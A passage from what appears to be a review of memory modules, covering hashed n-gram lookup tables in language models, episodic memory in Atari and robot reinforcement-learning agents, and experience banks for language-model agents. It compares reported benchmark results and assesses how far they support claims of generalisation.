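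The model multiplies the value by the gate, ṽ_t = α_t v_t, and adds the result to its internal vector, together with a small correction from a convolution that also covers three earlier positions:

h_t ← h_t + ṽ_t + SiLU(Conv(RMSNorm(ṽ)))_t

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. When the gate is near zero, the model in effect uses nothing from the table. A kNN-LM cannot do this because its neighbour weights must sum to one. The hash functions return rows for every sequence, including those that never appeared in training. These rows may be untrained or trained on other phrases, and only the gate can exclude them.

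### A table or more experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The other experts' parameters are inactive for that token and add capacity without adding computation. Unread table rows are also inactive, so Cheng and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between experts and rows.

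They trained models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of them active, and varied only how the inactive parameters were split between the table and the experts. Loss was lowest when the table got 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. At the larger size, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4%. Models with as much as 60% in the table still matched the experts-only model.

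They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. All three models below use 3.8 billion active parameters per token, and the first two also have the same total number of parameters.

| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion | With table, 26.7 billion | With larger table, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
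| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (many little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The gain on MMLU is 3.0 points. The paper's abstract gives 3.4 points, which matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

The table helped reasoning most and rare knowledge least. PopQA has 14,267 questions, so a gain of 0.2 points is about 29 questions, which could easily be due to chance. The model with the larger table did gain 2.0 points on PopQA, but it has 12.8 billion more parameters than the model it was compared with.

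Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the layers that a table saves. An ordinary model takes about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person, and a table can supply that at once. The internal vectors at layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one. At equal pretraining loss, the model with a table was also better at finding several items hidden in a long text (97.0% against 84.2%).

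If this explanation is right, a lookup module could improve reasoning without storing any new knowledge. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this, using a module with no trained table. The module averages the model's existing vectors for the last few tokens. It then adds that average back in the middle layers if it points in a similar direction to the internal vector. Across six models, the module raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points, but the PopQA score by only 0.0 to 0.3.

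### Repeating the comparison

Alibaba's Qwen team ran a similar sweep in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Loss was again lowest with a quarter of the parameters in the table, at 1.197 against 1.202 for experts alone, but the benchmarks showed no clear gain. MMLU fell from 68.25 to 67.71 and its multilingual version from 58.32 to 56.22. Scores rose when the team added a table without removing any experts. MMLU went from 62.78 to between 64 and 65, and a Chinese exam benchmark kept improving as the table grew, from 66.91 to 74.94. This is a practical benefit because the extra parameters take up storage but add little computation. It doesn't show that a table is better than other uses of the same parameters.

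A fair comparison may also require tuning each model separately. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, studied Chorus, a related module with hashed tables for pairs and triples of tokens, in small models trained on Polish texts printed before 1918. Choosing the best learning rate separately for models with and without tables cut the tables' advantage by 34% to 54%, mainly because the plain models had been training too slowly. Cheng and colleagues used the same training settings for every division of parameters, so some of their gain might also disappear with tuning, although Engram and Chorus differ in design.

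After tuning, a model with a table as large as the rest of its network matched a plain model 1.34 times the size of that network at 16 million parameters, and 1.16 times at 349 million. Each added table parameter therefore replaced about a third of an ordinary one at most. Kocur's plain models get more from each parameter but need more computation, because they use all their parameters for every token. This trade-off differs from the one between table rows and inactive experts.

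### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also suppressed the table's output at test time without changing the rest of the model. Scores on factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, with TriviaQA lowest. Scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, stayed at 81% to 93% of their original level. They conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the table.

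Removing the table's output from a trained model doesn't measure how much the table adds. If the TriviaQA figure is for the 27-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 50.7 to about 15, while the matched model trained without a table scored 48.8. Most of the drop comes from the model having learned to rely on its table. Cheng and colleagues warn that the model never trained without the table's output.

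Kocur ran all three conditions on a quiz of 688 questions about facts, scored by whether the model found the right answer most probable.

| Model size without tables | Never had tables | With tables | Tables set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 7.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 47 million | 12.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| 107 million | 16.1% | 21.1% | 4.5% |
| 204 million | 23.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| 349 million | 23.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |

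At 204 million parameters, setting the tables to zero lowered the model's score by 16 points, but even with its tables intact the model did slightly worse than one trained without them. Only the gain from tables at 107 million parameters looks large, and two training runs of the same model without tables at that size also differed significantly on the quiz.

### Rare facts in released models

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model that uses Engram. It has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in the tables, which is about 27% of the inactive parameters and close to the best division in the earlier sweep. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens. Before post-training, it was comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model, which has three times as many parameters. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the tables, because the new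 model also has a different attention design and better training data. The model does show that the design works with a table 34 times the size of the one in the matched experiment.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the lookup tables to zero in this model and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The table below gives the change in points.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Chinese exam questions |
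|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −36.8 | −14.4 | −9.3 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | −12.9 | −9.7 | −5.2 | −4.5 |

Both models' scores fell most on PopQA, the test with the most little-known subjects, so their tables hold much rare knowledge. The drop again overstates the tables' benefit. Without its table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 52.4% to 15.6%, below the 19.2% that Cheng's much smaller model reached without ever having a table. With 552 billion parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would surely have learned more of these facts if it had been trained to store them in its ordinary weights.

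Chen and colleagues also split PopQA by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page each month. For this test they compressed each number in the tables to about one bit, which makes the retrieved vectors less accurate.

| Popularity of the subject | DeepSeek, full precision | Change | Qwen, full precision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 42.2% | −6.2 | 29.5% | −3.0 |
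| Second quarter | 44.2% | −4.6 | 26.9% | −3.7 |
| Third quarter | 51.7% | −3.1 | 36.3% | −2.6 |
| Most popular quarter | 71.5% | −1.5 | 65.5% | −0.7 |

The DeepSeek model lost about 15% of its correct answers on the least popular subjects and 2% on the most popular. The Qwen model showed the same pattern more weakly. The models may depend more on their tables for rare facts, or their recall of rare facts may be less robust, so that any disturbance would make a wrong answer more likely. Compressing the ordinary weights by a similar amount and splitting the scores by subject popularity would help to distinguish these explanations.

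The gate values support the first explanation. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate that Chen and colleagues examined was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". With full-precision tables the model correctly named Anthony Burgess, and with compressed ones it named Ellen Gilchrist. They also counted how often each row for word pairs in the model's second layer was used in 115 million tokens of text. Across 4,000 PopQA questions, rows with more than 1,000 uses in that sample accounted for 32% of lookups but only 3.8% of the estimated effect on the model's output. Rows with no uses in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups and 23% of the effect. Those rows are rare rather than new, since the model's training text was hundreds of thousands of times larger than the sample.

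This preference for rare phrases may develop only with long training. Chen and colleagues cite a small model, trained on 82 million tokens, whose gate favoured frequent phrases, but progressively less as training continued.

The models therefore use their tables heavily for rare facts, but the matched comparison found almost no gain on PopQA. Both findings could hold if the experts would have stored most of the same facts without the tables. Alternatively, a table of 5.7 billion parameters may be too small, and 262 billion tokens too few, to show a benefit on rare facts. Scoring a matched pair of larger models on the same four popularity groups would test this second explanation.

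### Tables with other keys and values

Several groups have changed what the table stores or how the model finds a row. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) fill a table in advance with internal vectors from a larger model, then freeze it. The table covers the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, and the system uses the longest match. When nothing matches, it uses a trained Engram table instead.

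With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, the average score over nine benchmarks was 51.95 for experts alone, 52.43 with Engram and 53.86 with the pre-built table. With 0.92 billion, Engram scored slightly lower than experts alone (45.03 against 45.62), while the pre-built tables scored between 45.83 and 46.98. These models match only in trainable parameters, because the pre-built tables add frozen vectors that carry over what the larger model learned from its own training data. Rare phrases gain least from this design because it sends them to the fallback.

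*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) computes the address from the model's internal vector instead of the tokens. It splits a learned projection of that vector into groups of four numbers and records only which numbers are positive, so each group becomes one of 16 symbols. For each group, the last two or three symbols then pick out a row exactly, without hashing. Different words that produce similar internal vectors can share a row, so a rare phrase might benefit from training on a more common one. In models with 2 billion parameters, the average over five benchmarks was 1.41 points higher than with experts alone and 0.62 higher than with Engram. *FactorEngram* (2026) builds each entry from a shared set of vectors, so phrases can share components. Its largest reported gains were in finding information in long texts. General averages can't show whether sharing helps rare phrases.

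### Unfamiliar text and tasks

In the Qwen sweep, moving a quarter of the parameters into the table lowered the loss on familiar text but left perplexity at 5.55 on text from outside the training domain. With half the parameters in the table, it rose to 5.59. Kocur found that tables helped most on passages that repeated training text word for word. They also helped on passages that shared none of it, but these came from the same collection of old Polish texts, so they don't test a change of domain.

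A new kind of task can still use familiar phrases. A model that has never done a heating chore may retrieve useful vectors for "the microwave" when it has to heat an apple, but the table contains no record of how any chore went. Cheng and colleagues propose that the table could also help by freeing layers for reasoning. Their benchmarks are weak evidence about new kinds of task because they don't withhold any kind of task from training.

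The retrieved vectors can also hurt performance. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) criticises earlier work for focusing on average gains. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found that lookup tables help with some scientific questions and hurt with others, and it uses features of the question to decide whether to consult the table.

Adapting a table to a new domain takes further training. Zheng and colleagues added their module to already trained models, froze everything else, and trained the module on text from one field. This worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model on that text, and training the model and module together worked better than either. Training the module resembles refilling a memory but is slower, because the table has to learn the new knowledge by gradient descent from examples in the new domain.

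## Reinforcement learning: faster learning versus performance on new levels

Learning curves for video-game agents show that the older memory designs mostly made learning faster. Only some of the studies also test the agents on levels or tasks absent from training.

### Learning curves on 57 Atari games

*Neural Episodic Control* compares its agent, which looks up action values in a table, with agents that keep everything they have learned in their weights. The scores are human-normalised:

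(agent's score − score of random play) / (human's score − score of random play)

An agent that plays no better than chance scores 0%, and one that matches a human scores 100%. The table below gives the median over the 57 games. The deep Q-network, the standard baseline, estimates the future reward of each action and trains on randomly chosen past steps. Prioritised replay trains more often on the steps the network predicted worst. The last two columns show table-based agents, one with keys from random projections of the pixels (*Model-Free Episodic Control*) and one with trained keys (*Neural Episodic Control*).

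| Frames of play | Deep Q-network | Prioritised replay | Table, random keys | Table, trained keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

After a million frames, or about four and a half hours of play, the agent with trained keys was well ahead, while the deep Q-network was slightly worse than random. Between 20 and 40 million frames, the agent with trained keys gained 11 points, while prioritised replay gained 50 and took the lead. The agent with trained keys lost its lead even sooner on the mean score, which is dominated by a few games with very high scores. Prioritised replay was ahead by 20 million frames (165% against 122%), and at 40 million even the plain deep Q-network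 was slightly ahead (151% against 145%).

The memory may not account for the whole head start, because the agent differs from the baselines in two other ways. One is that it adds up 100 steps of reward before writing a value to memory, whereas the deep Q-network passes rewards back one step at a time. This difference probably explains a small part of the head start, because Q*(λ) and Retrace(λ) also pass rewards back over many steps and had reached only 13.0% and 17.3% after 10 million frames.

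The agents also differ in how they treat large rewards. The baselines clip every reward to the range −1 to 1 to keep training stable, which makes large and small rewards indistinguishable. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an agent can collect many small items or pick up a special item that lets it attack the enemies for a much larger reward. Agents trained on clipped rewards mostly ignore the special item, while the table-based agent actively pursues it. Much of this difference may come from leaving the rewards unclipped rather than from better learning from rare, valuable events.

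The comparison is cleaner in *Pong* and *Boxing*, because all their rewards already lie between −1 and 1. In both games the table-based agent learned far faster than the other agents but didn't reach a higher maximum score.

Each agent trained on the game it was scored on, so the study provides no evidence about new games. It shows that a memory can give a large early advantage that disappears with more training.

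### Why the table falls behind

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, blame poor generalisation to new screens within the same game. The table's estimate for a new screen is a weighted average of 50 stored values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. A network can learn a pattern from thousands of screens, such as the danger of a nearby enemy, and apply it to a screen that looks quite different. The table also fills up with near-identical screens.

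This explanation is plausible, but the learning curves alone can't confirm it. Another possible cause is that many stored values date from when the agent played badly, and the table corrects them slowly.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to use the table only during training. Their agent is a deep Q-network trained to minimise

L = (Q − S)² + λ(Q − H)²

Q is the network's estimate for an action. S is the usual target, the next reward plus the network's estimate of the rewards that follow. H, stored in the table, is the highest total reward the agent has obtained after taking that action on that screen. Suppose S is 3, H is 10 and λ is 0.1, the paper's value. The loss is then smallest at Q = (3 + 0.1 × 10)/1.1 ≈ 3.6, so one good past result raises the estimate a little. When it plays, the agent uses only the network to choose actions.

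After 40 million frames, this agent's median score was 92.8%, compared with 83.3% for the agent in *Neural Episodic Control* and 89.0% for prioritised replay. Lin and colleagues also ran it for 200 million frames on four games. It stayed ahead of the deep Q-network, but they did only one training run per game.

The method works best when the same states keep coming back. It reduces each screen to four numbers and then needs an exact match in the table. In most games it usually found one, often more than 95% of the time. It also assumes that the game responds in much the same way each time. If an action gives a reward of 10 once in ten tries and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 1, but H becomes 10 after a single success.

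Exact matching fails in robot control, because joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with a network trained on the stored episodes. They compute its training targets by working backwards through each episode:

R_t = r_t + γ max(R_{t+1}, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}))

Suppose a simulated robot walks well and then falls, earning nothing for the rest of its episode. If the network has learned from similar moments in other episodes that the position before the fall is usually worth 50, the target uses 50 instead of 0. In effect, this joins the good start of one episode to the good ending of another, even though the two never shared a state. Always taking the maximum favours overestimates, so Hu and colleagues use one network to choose where to switch from the real rewards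 to an estimate, and a second to value that choice. On simulated robots, the method clearly beat earlier ways of learning from whole episodes, and it also improved on the baselines in Atari games.

In both designs, the stored episodes provide better training targets and generalisation comes from the weights, much as in complementary learning systems theory. However, both teams tested their agents on the games and robots they had trained on.

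### Memories that also raised the final score

Other designs have improved the final score as well as the speed of learning. *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) added a second network that searches an agent's stored episodes. In the Atari experiments, this network took a random batch of 256 stored fragments, picked the ten most relevant, and then the ten most relevant moments within those. Each moment's key summarises what led up to it and its value what happened afterwards, so the agent receives information about how similar situations turned out.

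Over two billion steps on Atari, Goyal and colleagues' retrieval agent had a mean human-normalised score about 11% higher than the same agent without retrieval. The table-based agent had lost its lead after far less practice, at 40 million frames. When Goyal and colleagues searched with the agent's own internal state instead of a separate one, a design they compare to *Neural Episodic Control*, the agent did no better than the baseline. They also kept the extra network but cut off its access to the stored episodes, and concluded that the gain didn't come merely from extra parameters and computation.

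They also trained a single network on recorded play from 40 BabyAI tasks, in which an agent moves between rooms on a grid to carry out instructions. The table gives the average success rate for two amounts of training data.

| Episodes in the store at test time | 50,000 training episodes per task | 200,000 training episodes per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 45% |
| Current task only | 48% | 64% |
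| All 40 tasks | 55% | 74% |

The benefit of the full store grew from 23 to 29 points as the training data increased, so more data did not make the memory redundant within this range. Episodes from other tasks also helped. On the 15 tasks made up of parts of other tasks, such as fetching a key and then going to a door, the agent took its information from other tasks 54% of the time, compared with 21% on the rest.

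All 40 tasks were in the training data, and Goyal and colleagues list adapting to a new task as future work. This design could also struggle with rare cases, because it searches only a random batch of the stored fragments. If a store holds 100,000 fragments and five are relevant, a batch of 256 has about a 1.3% chance of including any of them.

A more recent method, from Miao's *Learning From Failures* (2026), stores the last steps before a simulated robot falls or collides. During training, the agent proposes five or ten actions at each step, and the system picks the one least like the stored failures. Miao combined this with three standard learning algorithms on four simulated robots. On average, agents with the memory needed about a third less practice to match the same algorithm without it.

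The gains in final performance were smaller. With one of the algorithms, soft actor-critic, the best average score rose by about 3% on the humanoid robot, 4% on the one-legged hopper, 14% on the four-legged ant and 15% on the two-legged walker. Scores varied enough between training runs that some of these differences could be chance. An older memory-based method did worse than plain soft actor-critic on three of the four robots, so adding a memory doesn't always speed up learning. The agents were tested on the same four robots they trained on.

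### Held-out levels with a memory wiped after each episode

Faulkner and colleagues designed 13 tasks to test whether agents with a memory could handle levels they hadn't trained on. Some tasks imitate psychology experiments, such as those that test whether a subject recognises a picture seen earlier. In others, the agent spots the difference between two rooms, finds its way back to a goal, or works out an ordering from pairs of objects. The held-out levels changed the scale of each task and details such as colours, images or goal locations.

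The full agent combines an LSTM, a memory that stores the LSTM's internal state at every step, and a training objective that makes the agent predict upcoming observations. The researchers removed these parts in various combinations. Scores are human-normalised and averaged over the 13 tasks.

| Agent | Training levels | Medium scale | Extra-large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
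| LSTM + memory | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| LSTM + prediction objective | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| LSTM + memory + prediction objective | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

Adding the memory to the LSTM raised scores by about 6 points on the training levels and 10 on the held-out ones. With the prediction objective, it raised them by 13 to 15 points on all three sets of levels. The memory's benefit therefore carried over to new levels. However, the results come from three training runs with sizeable errors, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The gap between training and held-out levels remained large for every agent.

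Results differ greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In one task, the agent searches an empty arena for an invisible goal, with only the sky to navigate by. Each time it reaches the goal, it reappears at a random place and must find the goal again, so remembering the location helps. The goal moves at the start of each new episode. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Player | Training levels | Medium arena | Extra-large arena |
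|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| LSTM + prediction objective | 10.48 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| LSTM + memory + prediction objective | 13.04 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Human | 4.90 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

In training, the full agent scored more than twice as much as a human, but on the held-out levels it did only slightly better than random. The medium arena is 15 units wide, between the training sizes of 10 and 20, so size alone can't explain the failure there. The training goals always appeared in the northwest or southeast quarter of the arena, and the held-out goals in the other two. The agent may have learned to search only where goals had appeared in training. If so, the memory had little to store, because the agent rarely found the goal.

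The memory worked well on new levels when the agent was certain to see what it needed to remember. In one task, the agent sees a series of images, each with a direction, and has to look in the right direction when an image returns. The LSTM with the memory scored 50 out of 50 in training. On the held-out levels, which used new images, it scored 40 out of 40 on the medium level and 72 out of 75 on the extra-large one. Without the memory, the LSTM scored 33, 27 and 32. In the ordering task, the memory raised the LSTM's score only slightly in training (from 8.7 to 9.0) but more on the held-out levels (from 5.3 to 6.8 and from 7.3 to 8.8).

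The memory could also lower scores. In a task where the agent has to remember a digit and then find where it appeared, the plain LSTM scored 37 in training and the LSTM with a memory scored 26. The plain LSTM also did better on both held-out levels, by smaller margins.

The agent wipes its memory after each episode, so none of these results can show whether a record of past levels helps with the next one.

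### New environments with the store refilled

In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) tested a persistent store on entire games and robot tasks withheld from training. Before testing, they refilled the store with expert demonstrations from the new environment: 25 to 100 demonstrations for each robot-arm task, 10,000 to 25,000 steps of play for each Atari game, and 2 to 20 demonstrations for each game in the Procgen collection.

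The agent, called REGENT, finds the 19 stored states closest to the current one and gives them to a Transformer along with the actions that the expert took. It then mixes the Transformer's choice with the action from the single closest state:

π = e^(−10d) π_nearest + (1 − e^(−10d)) π_Transformer

Here d is the distance to the closest stored state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The copied action gets about 90% of the weight at d = 0.01, 37% at d = 0.1, and less than 1% at d = 0.5. Like the distance rules for language-model datastores, this weighting limits the harm from copying when the store has nothing relevant. Without the mixing, the agent played no better than random in the new environments.

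REGENT beat larger agents that had trained on more data, including one fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. A much simpler agent, which copies the action from the closest stored state and has no network for choosing actions, also matched or beat those larger agents. It had no experience of other games, so its success came entirely from the new demonstrations. REGENT consistently beat this simpler agent. The difference is what training on other environments added, and it came through REGENT's weights, because at test time the store held only demonstrations of the new environment.

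Sridhar and colleagues also prove a bound on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert. It depends on the state that lies farthest from any demonstration, at distance d_max. In an episode of H steps, the loss is at most

min{H, H²(1 − e^(−10 d_max))}

The bound shrinks as the demonstrations cover more of the environment, but it is very loose. For an episode of 100 steps, it is informative only if every state lies within about 0.001 of a demonstration. In practice, REGENT performed poorly on two Atari games that last about ten times as long as *Pong*, and on robots whose bodies differed from those in training.

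In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024), the agent gets no demonstrations of the new task. The store starts empty, and the agent adds each of its own attempts as it finishes. When it searches the store, it favours fragments that resemble the current situation and come from attempts with a high total reward. The weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next must come from the store.

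In grid-worlds where the agent has to find a goal, the retrieval method of Schmied and colleagues clearly outperformed earlier methods that keep whole past episodes in the network's input. It needed only the last 50 steps, while the others used between 200 and 2,000. On simulated robots and Procgen games, it also did better on tasks withheld from training, but none of the methods improved from one attempt to the next. Its store is empty during the first attempt, so its advantage there probably came from weights trained with retrieval, not from experience collected on the new task. Schmied and colleagues present the lack of improvement across attempts as a current limit of such methods in complex environments.

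### Old experience and a new goal

A store might also help when the agent has a new goal in a place it has been before. In experiments from the 1920s and 1930s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry, they ran straight to the food. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something that was useless to them at the time.

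Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks mostly fail to use experience from one goal to pursue another when they store it only in their weights. Training on an episode changes the weights to help with that episode's goal and may not preserve information that only another goal would require. An agent trained to reach particular objects in a maze did well on those objects but failed to find others that it had only passed. If a system retrieves the whole episode, the network can use its record of the other objects to work out a route to them, but a table of action values has no such record.

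In tests by Lampinen and colleagues, which included language and navigation tasks, a system with retrieval generalised better on many of these problems. It used oracle retrieval, meaning the researchers ensured it received the right past episodes, so the results are an upper limit on what a real search could achieve. The network must also be able to use retrieved episodes, and the researchers found that training examples in which earlier parts help with later parts were important for learning this.

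*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) tests whether memories from one task help with another, using two text-based BabyAI tasks, going to an object and picking one up. On the pick-up task, it reports a success rate of 0.30 for a baseline that used raw states, 0.39 with memories from the go-to task and 0.52 with memories from the pick-up task itself. The go-to memories therefore gave about 40% of the improvement that the pick-up memories gave. On the go-to task, pick-up memories did nearly as well as go-to memories (0.75 against 0.83). This is a mild test of transfer, since an agent has to reach an object before it can pick it up.

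Newer language-model agents have also used a fixed memory in changed surroundings. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), one such agent succeeded on 52% of a set of simulated robot tasks in both the standard and the randomised scenes.

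## Language-model agents: whether stored experience helps on unseen tasks

Researchers can check whether stored experience helps a language-model agent with new tasks by filling an experience bank with experience from one set of tasks, freezing it, and testing the agent on another set, with the model's weights unchanged. How much the bank helps depends largely on what the two sets have in common.

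### New customers at the same shop

τ²-Bench tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and changes records in a database, for example to cancel an order or exchange an item. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, divided its 114 retail tasks into three groups. A separate agent studied failures on 16 of them and wrote a memory to prevent such failures. The researchers used 12 more tasks to screen revisions and kept the other 86 for the final test.

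The memory contains written procedures called skills, rules for when to show the agent each skill, and a list of the customer's unfinished requests. One skill came from a failed exchange in which the agent entered the original item's number as the replacement's. The revised skill tells the agent to look up the new item's number first.

Yu and colleagues built the memory in three separate runs, revising it over several rounds. With the starting memory, which had no skills, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of its attempts at the held-out tasks. The table gives its success rate with later versions.

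| Run | First version | Second version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.1% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| B | 64.5% | 64.8% | 57.9% |
| C | 64.5% | 71.5% | 63.4% |

Eight of the nine versions of the memory raised the success rate by 9 to 17 points. The ninth, the last version in run B, had a fault in its rules that kept the agent from using the memory on any held-out task, and its small gain was within the margin of error. That margin was about 7 points either way for a repeat run of the same memory, so most differences between versions could be chance. The 17-point gain is probably optimistic because it is the best of nine results on the same 86 tasks.

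The researchers also built memories from failures on airline tasks and tested them on 25 and 29 held-out tasks. Neither memory produced a measurable gain. The agent already succeeded 73% and 81% of the time, and it used the memory on only about half of the tasks. Yu and colleagues say the held-out tasks no longer contained the kind of failure the memory could repair. With so few tasks, the test could also have missed a gain of several percentage points.

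The stored skills may account for only a small part of the retail gain. In another comparison on retail tasks, the agent scored 83.6% with the full memory and 82.0% when it had the list of unfinished requests but no skills. Showing it every skill at every turn lowered the score to 65.6%. The list is working memory because it reminds the agent of things it has agreed to do but not yet entered in the database, although past failures shaped what the agent tracks.

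A memory built with one mid-sized model also helped other models. It raised the retail success rate from 58.3% to 76.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 72.4% to 87.9% for Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 5 points, which could be chance. These runs are a weaker test of unseen tasks because they covered all 114 tasks, including those used to build the memory. Even the 86 held-out tasks are new only in the customer and the request, with the same shop, policies and agent tools.

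### Learning only from failures

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested more broadly whether agents can learn from failures alone. They compared three kinds of memory. ReasoningBank stores short written lessons, SkillOpt edits an instruction document, and Evo-Harness builds up general strategies and topic-specific procedures. They used ten models, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not test every model with every method.

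For each model, the researchers picked tasks that the model had failed three times in a row. The agent started with an empty memory and worked through these tasks. Only its failed attempts could change the memory, and the agent never saw the official verdict or the correct answer. The researchers froze the memory at several points and tested the agent on held-out tasks.

| Environment | Tasks that fill the memory | Held-out tasks | What is new in the held-out tasks |
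|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Up to 200 | 134 | The rooms, with the same six types of chore |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Up to 50 | 100 | The requests, in the same three industries |
| WebArena (four working websites) | Up to 30 per site | 27 to 47 per site | The tasks, on the same site |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Up to 80 | 80 | The shopping requests, in the same product categories |

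None of these held-out sets involves a new kind of environment, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation, yet most agents gained little or got worse.

After each update, the agent retried the tasks it had just failed and solved some of them, though some of those retries might have succeeded without the memory. On WebArena's forum site, the agent running on Qwen3.5-35B solved 11% of its failed tasks on retry, but its held-out successes fell from 15 of 27 to 13. With Qwen3.5-4B they fell from 7 to 2. On WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. Some scores did improve, such as that of Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6% to 32.2% on WebShop. Extending the training sequence to 800 household chores did not produce lasting gains either. The agents tried each held-out task only once per test, so the small changes may be due to chance, but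 the lack of improvement was consistent across methods, models and environments.

Part of the problem is that agents misdiagnosed their failures. In one household chore, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. It then stored a lesson that described the exhaustive search as a success and recommended doing the same in future. Three annotators checked the stored updates for errors of this kind. The table gives the percentage of household-chore updates with each error, and one update can have several.

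| Error | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a step that contributed to the failure | 41.3 | 29.9 | 21.2 |
| Blames the wrong cause | 46.5 | 38.6 | 31.0 |
| Drops a condition or overstates a lesson | 32.6 | 31.5 | 25.7 |
| Gives advice likely to cause new failures | 35.5 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

Zhao and colleagues kept only memory entries that people had checked by hand and tested them in five combinations of model, method and environment. The entries improved the agents' retries in all five, but in four of them the final scores on held-out tasks were no better than with no memory. The lessons were correct but too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

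Qwen3.5-27B's held-out scores rose more when it learned only from successful attempts than when it learned only from failures. Learning from a random mixture of tasks, with both successes and failures, generally produced gains in between. Telling the agent the official verdict on its failures helped a little, as did letting it return to a failed task to investigate. A successful attempt shows a complete sequence of steps that works, whereas a failure leaves the agent to guess what would have worked. However, the successes came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, and the failures from tasks it had failed all three times. The two sets therefore differ in difficulty as well as outcome, and the easier tasks may have more in common with the held-out ones.

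Better diagnosis of failures may explain why Yu and colleagues did get held-out gains from them. Their system records which requests are open, which skills the agent has seen and which database changes succeeded. To test whether this record helps, they planted a fault in one part of a functioning memory and asked a language model to find it. The model picked the right part 65% of the time from the detailed record, 37% from the plain transcript and 13% from the outcome alone. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33%. Screening revisions on separate tasks is probably not the main reason for the gains, because SkillOpt also does this and its held-out gains were small.

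### From one kind of coding task to another

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on several benchmarks and turned its attempts into memories. Before testing the agent on a benchmark, they removed all memories that came from it. The agent then received the three remaining memories most similar to its task, or to a short plan it had written for the task.

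The four formats, from most to least concrete, were a transcript of commands and their output, a workflow of reusable commands, a summary with an analysis of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and an "insight", which is a general lesson without file names or other specifics. The table gives the number of tasks GPT-5-mini solved within three attempts, calculated from the published rates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Transcripts | Insights |
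|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 100 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 |
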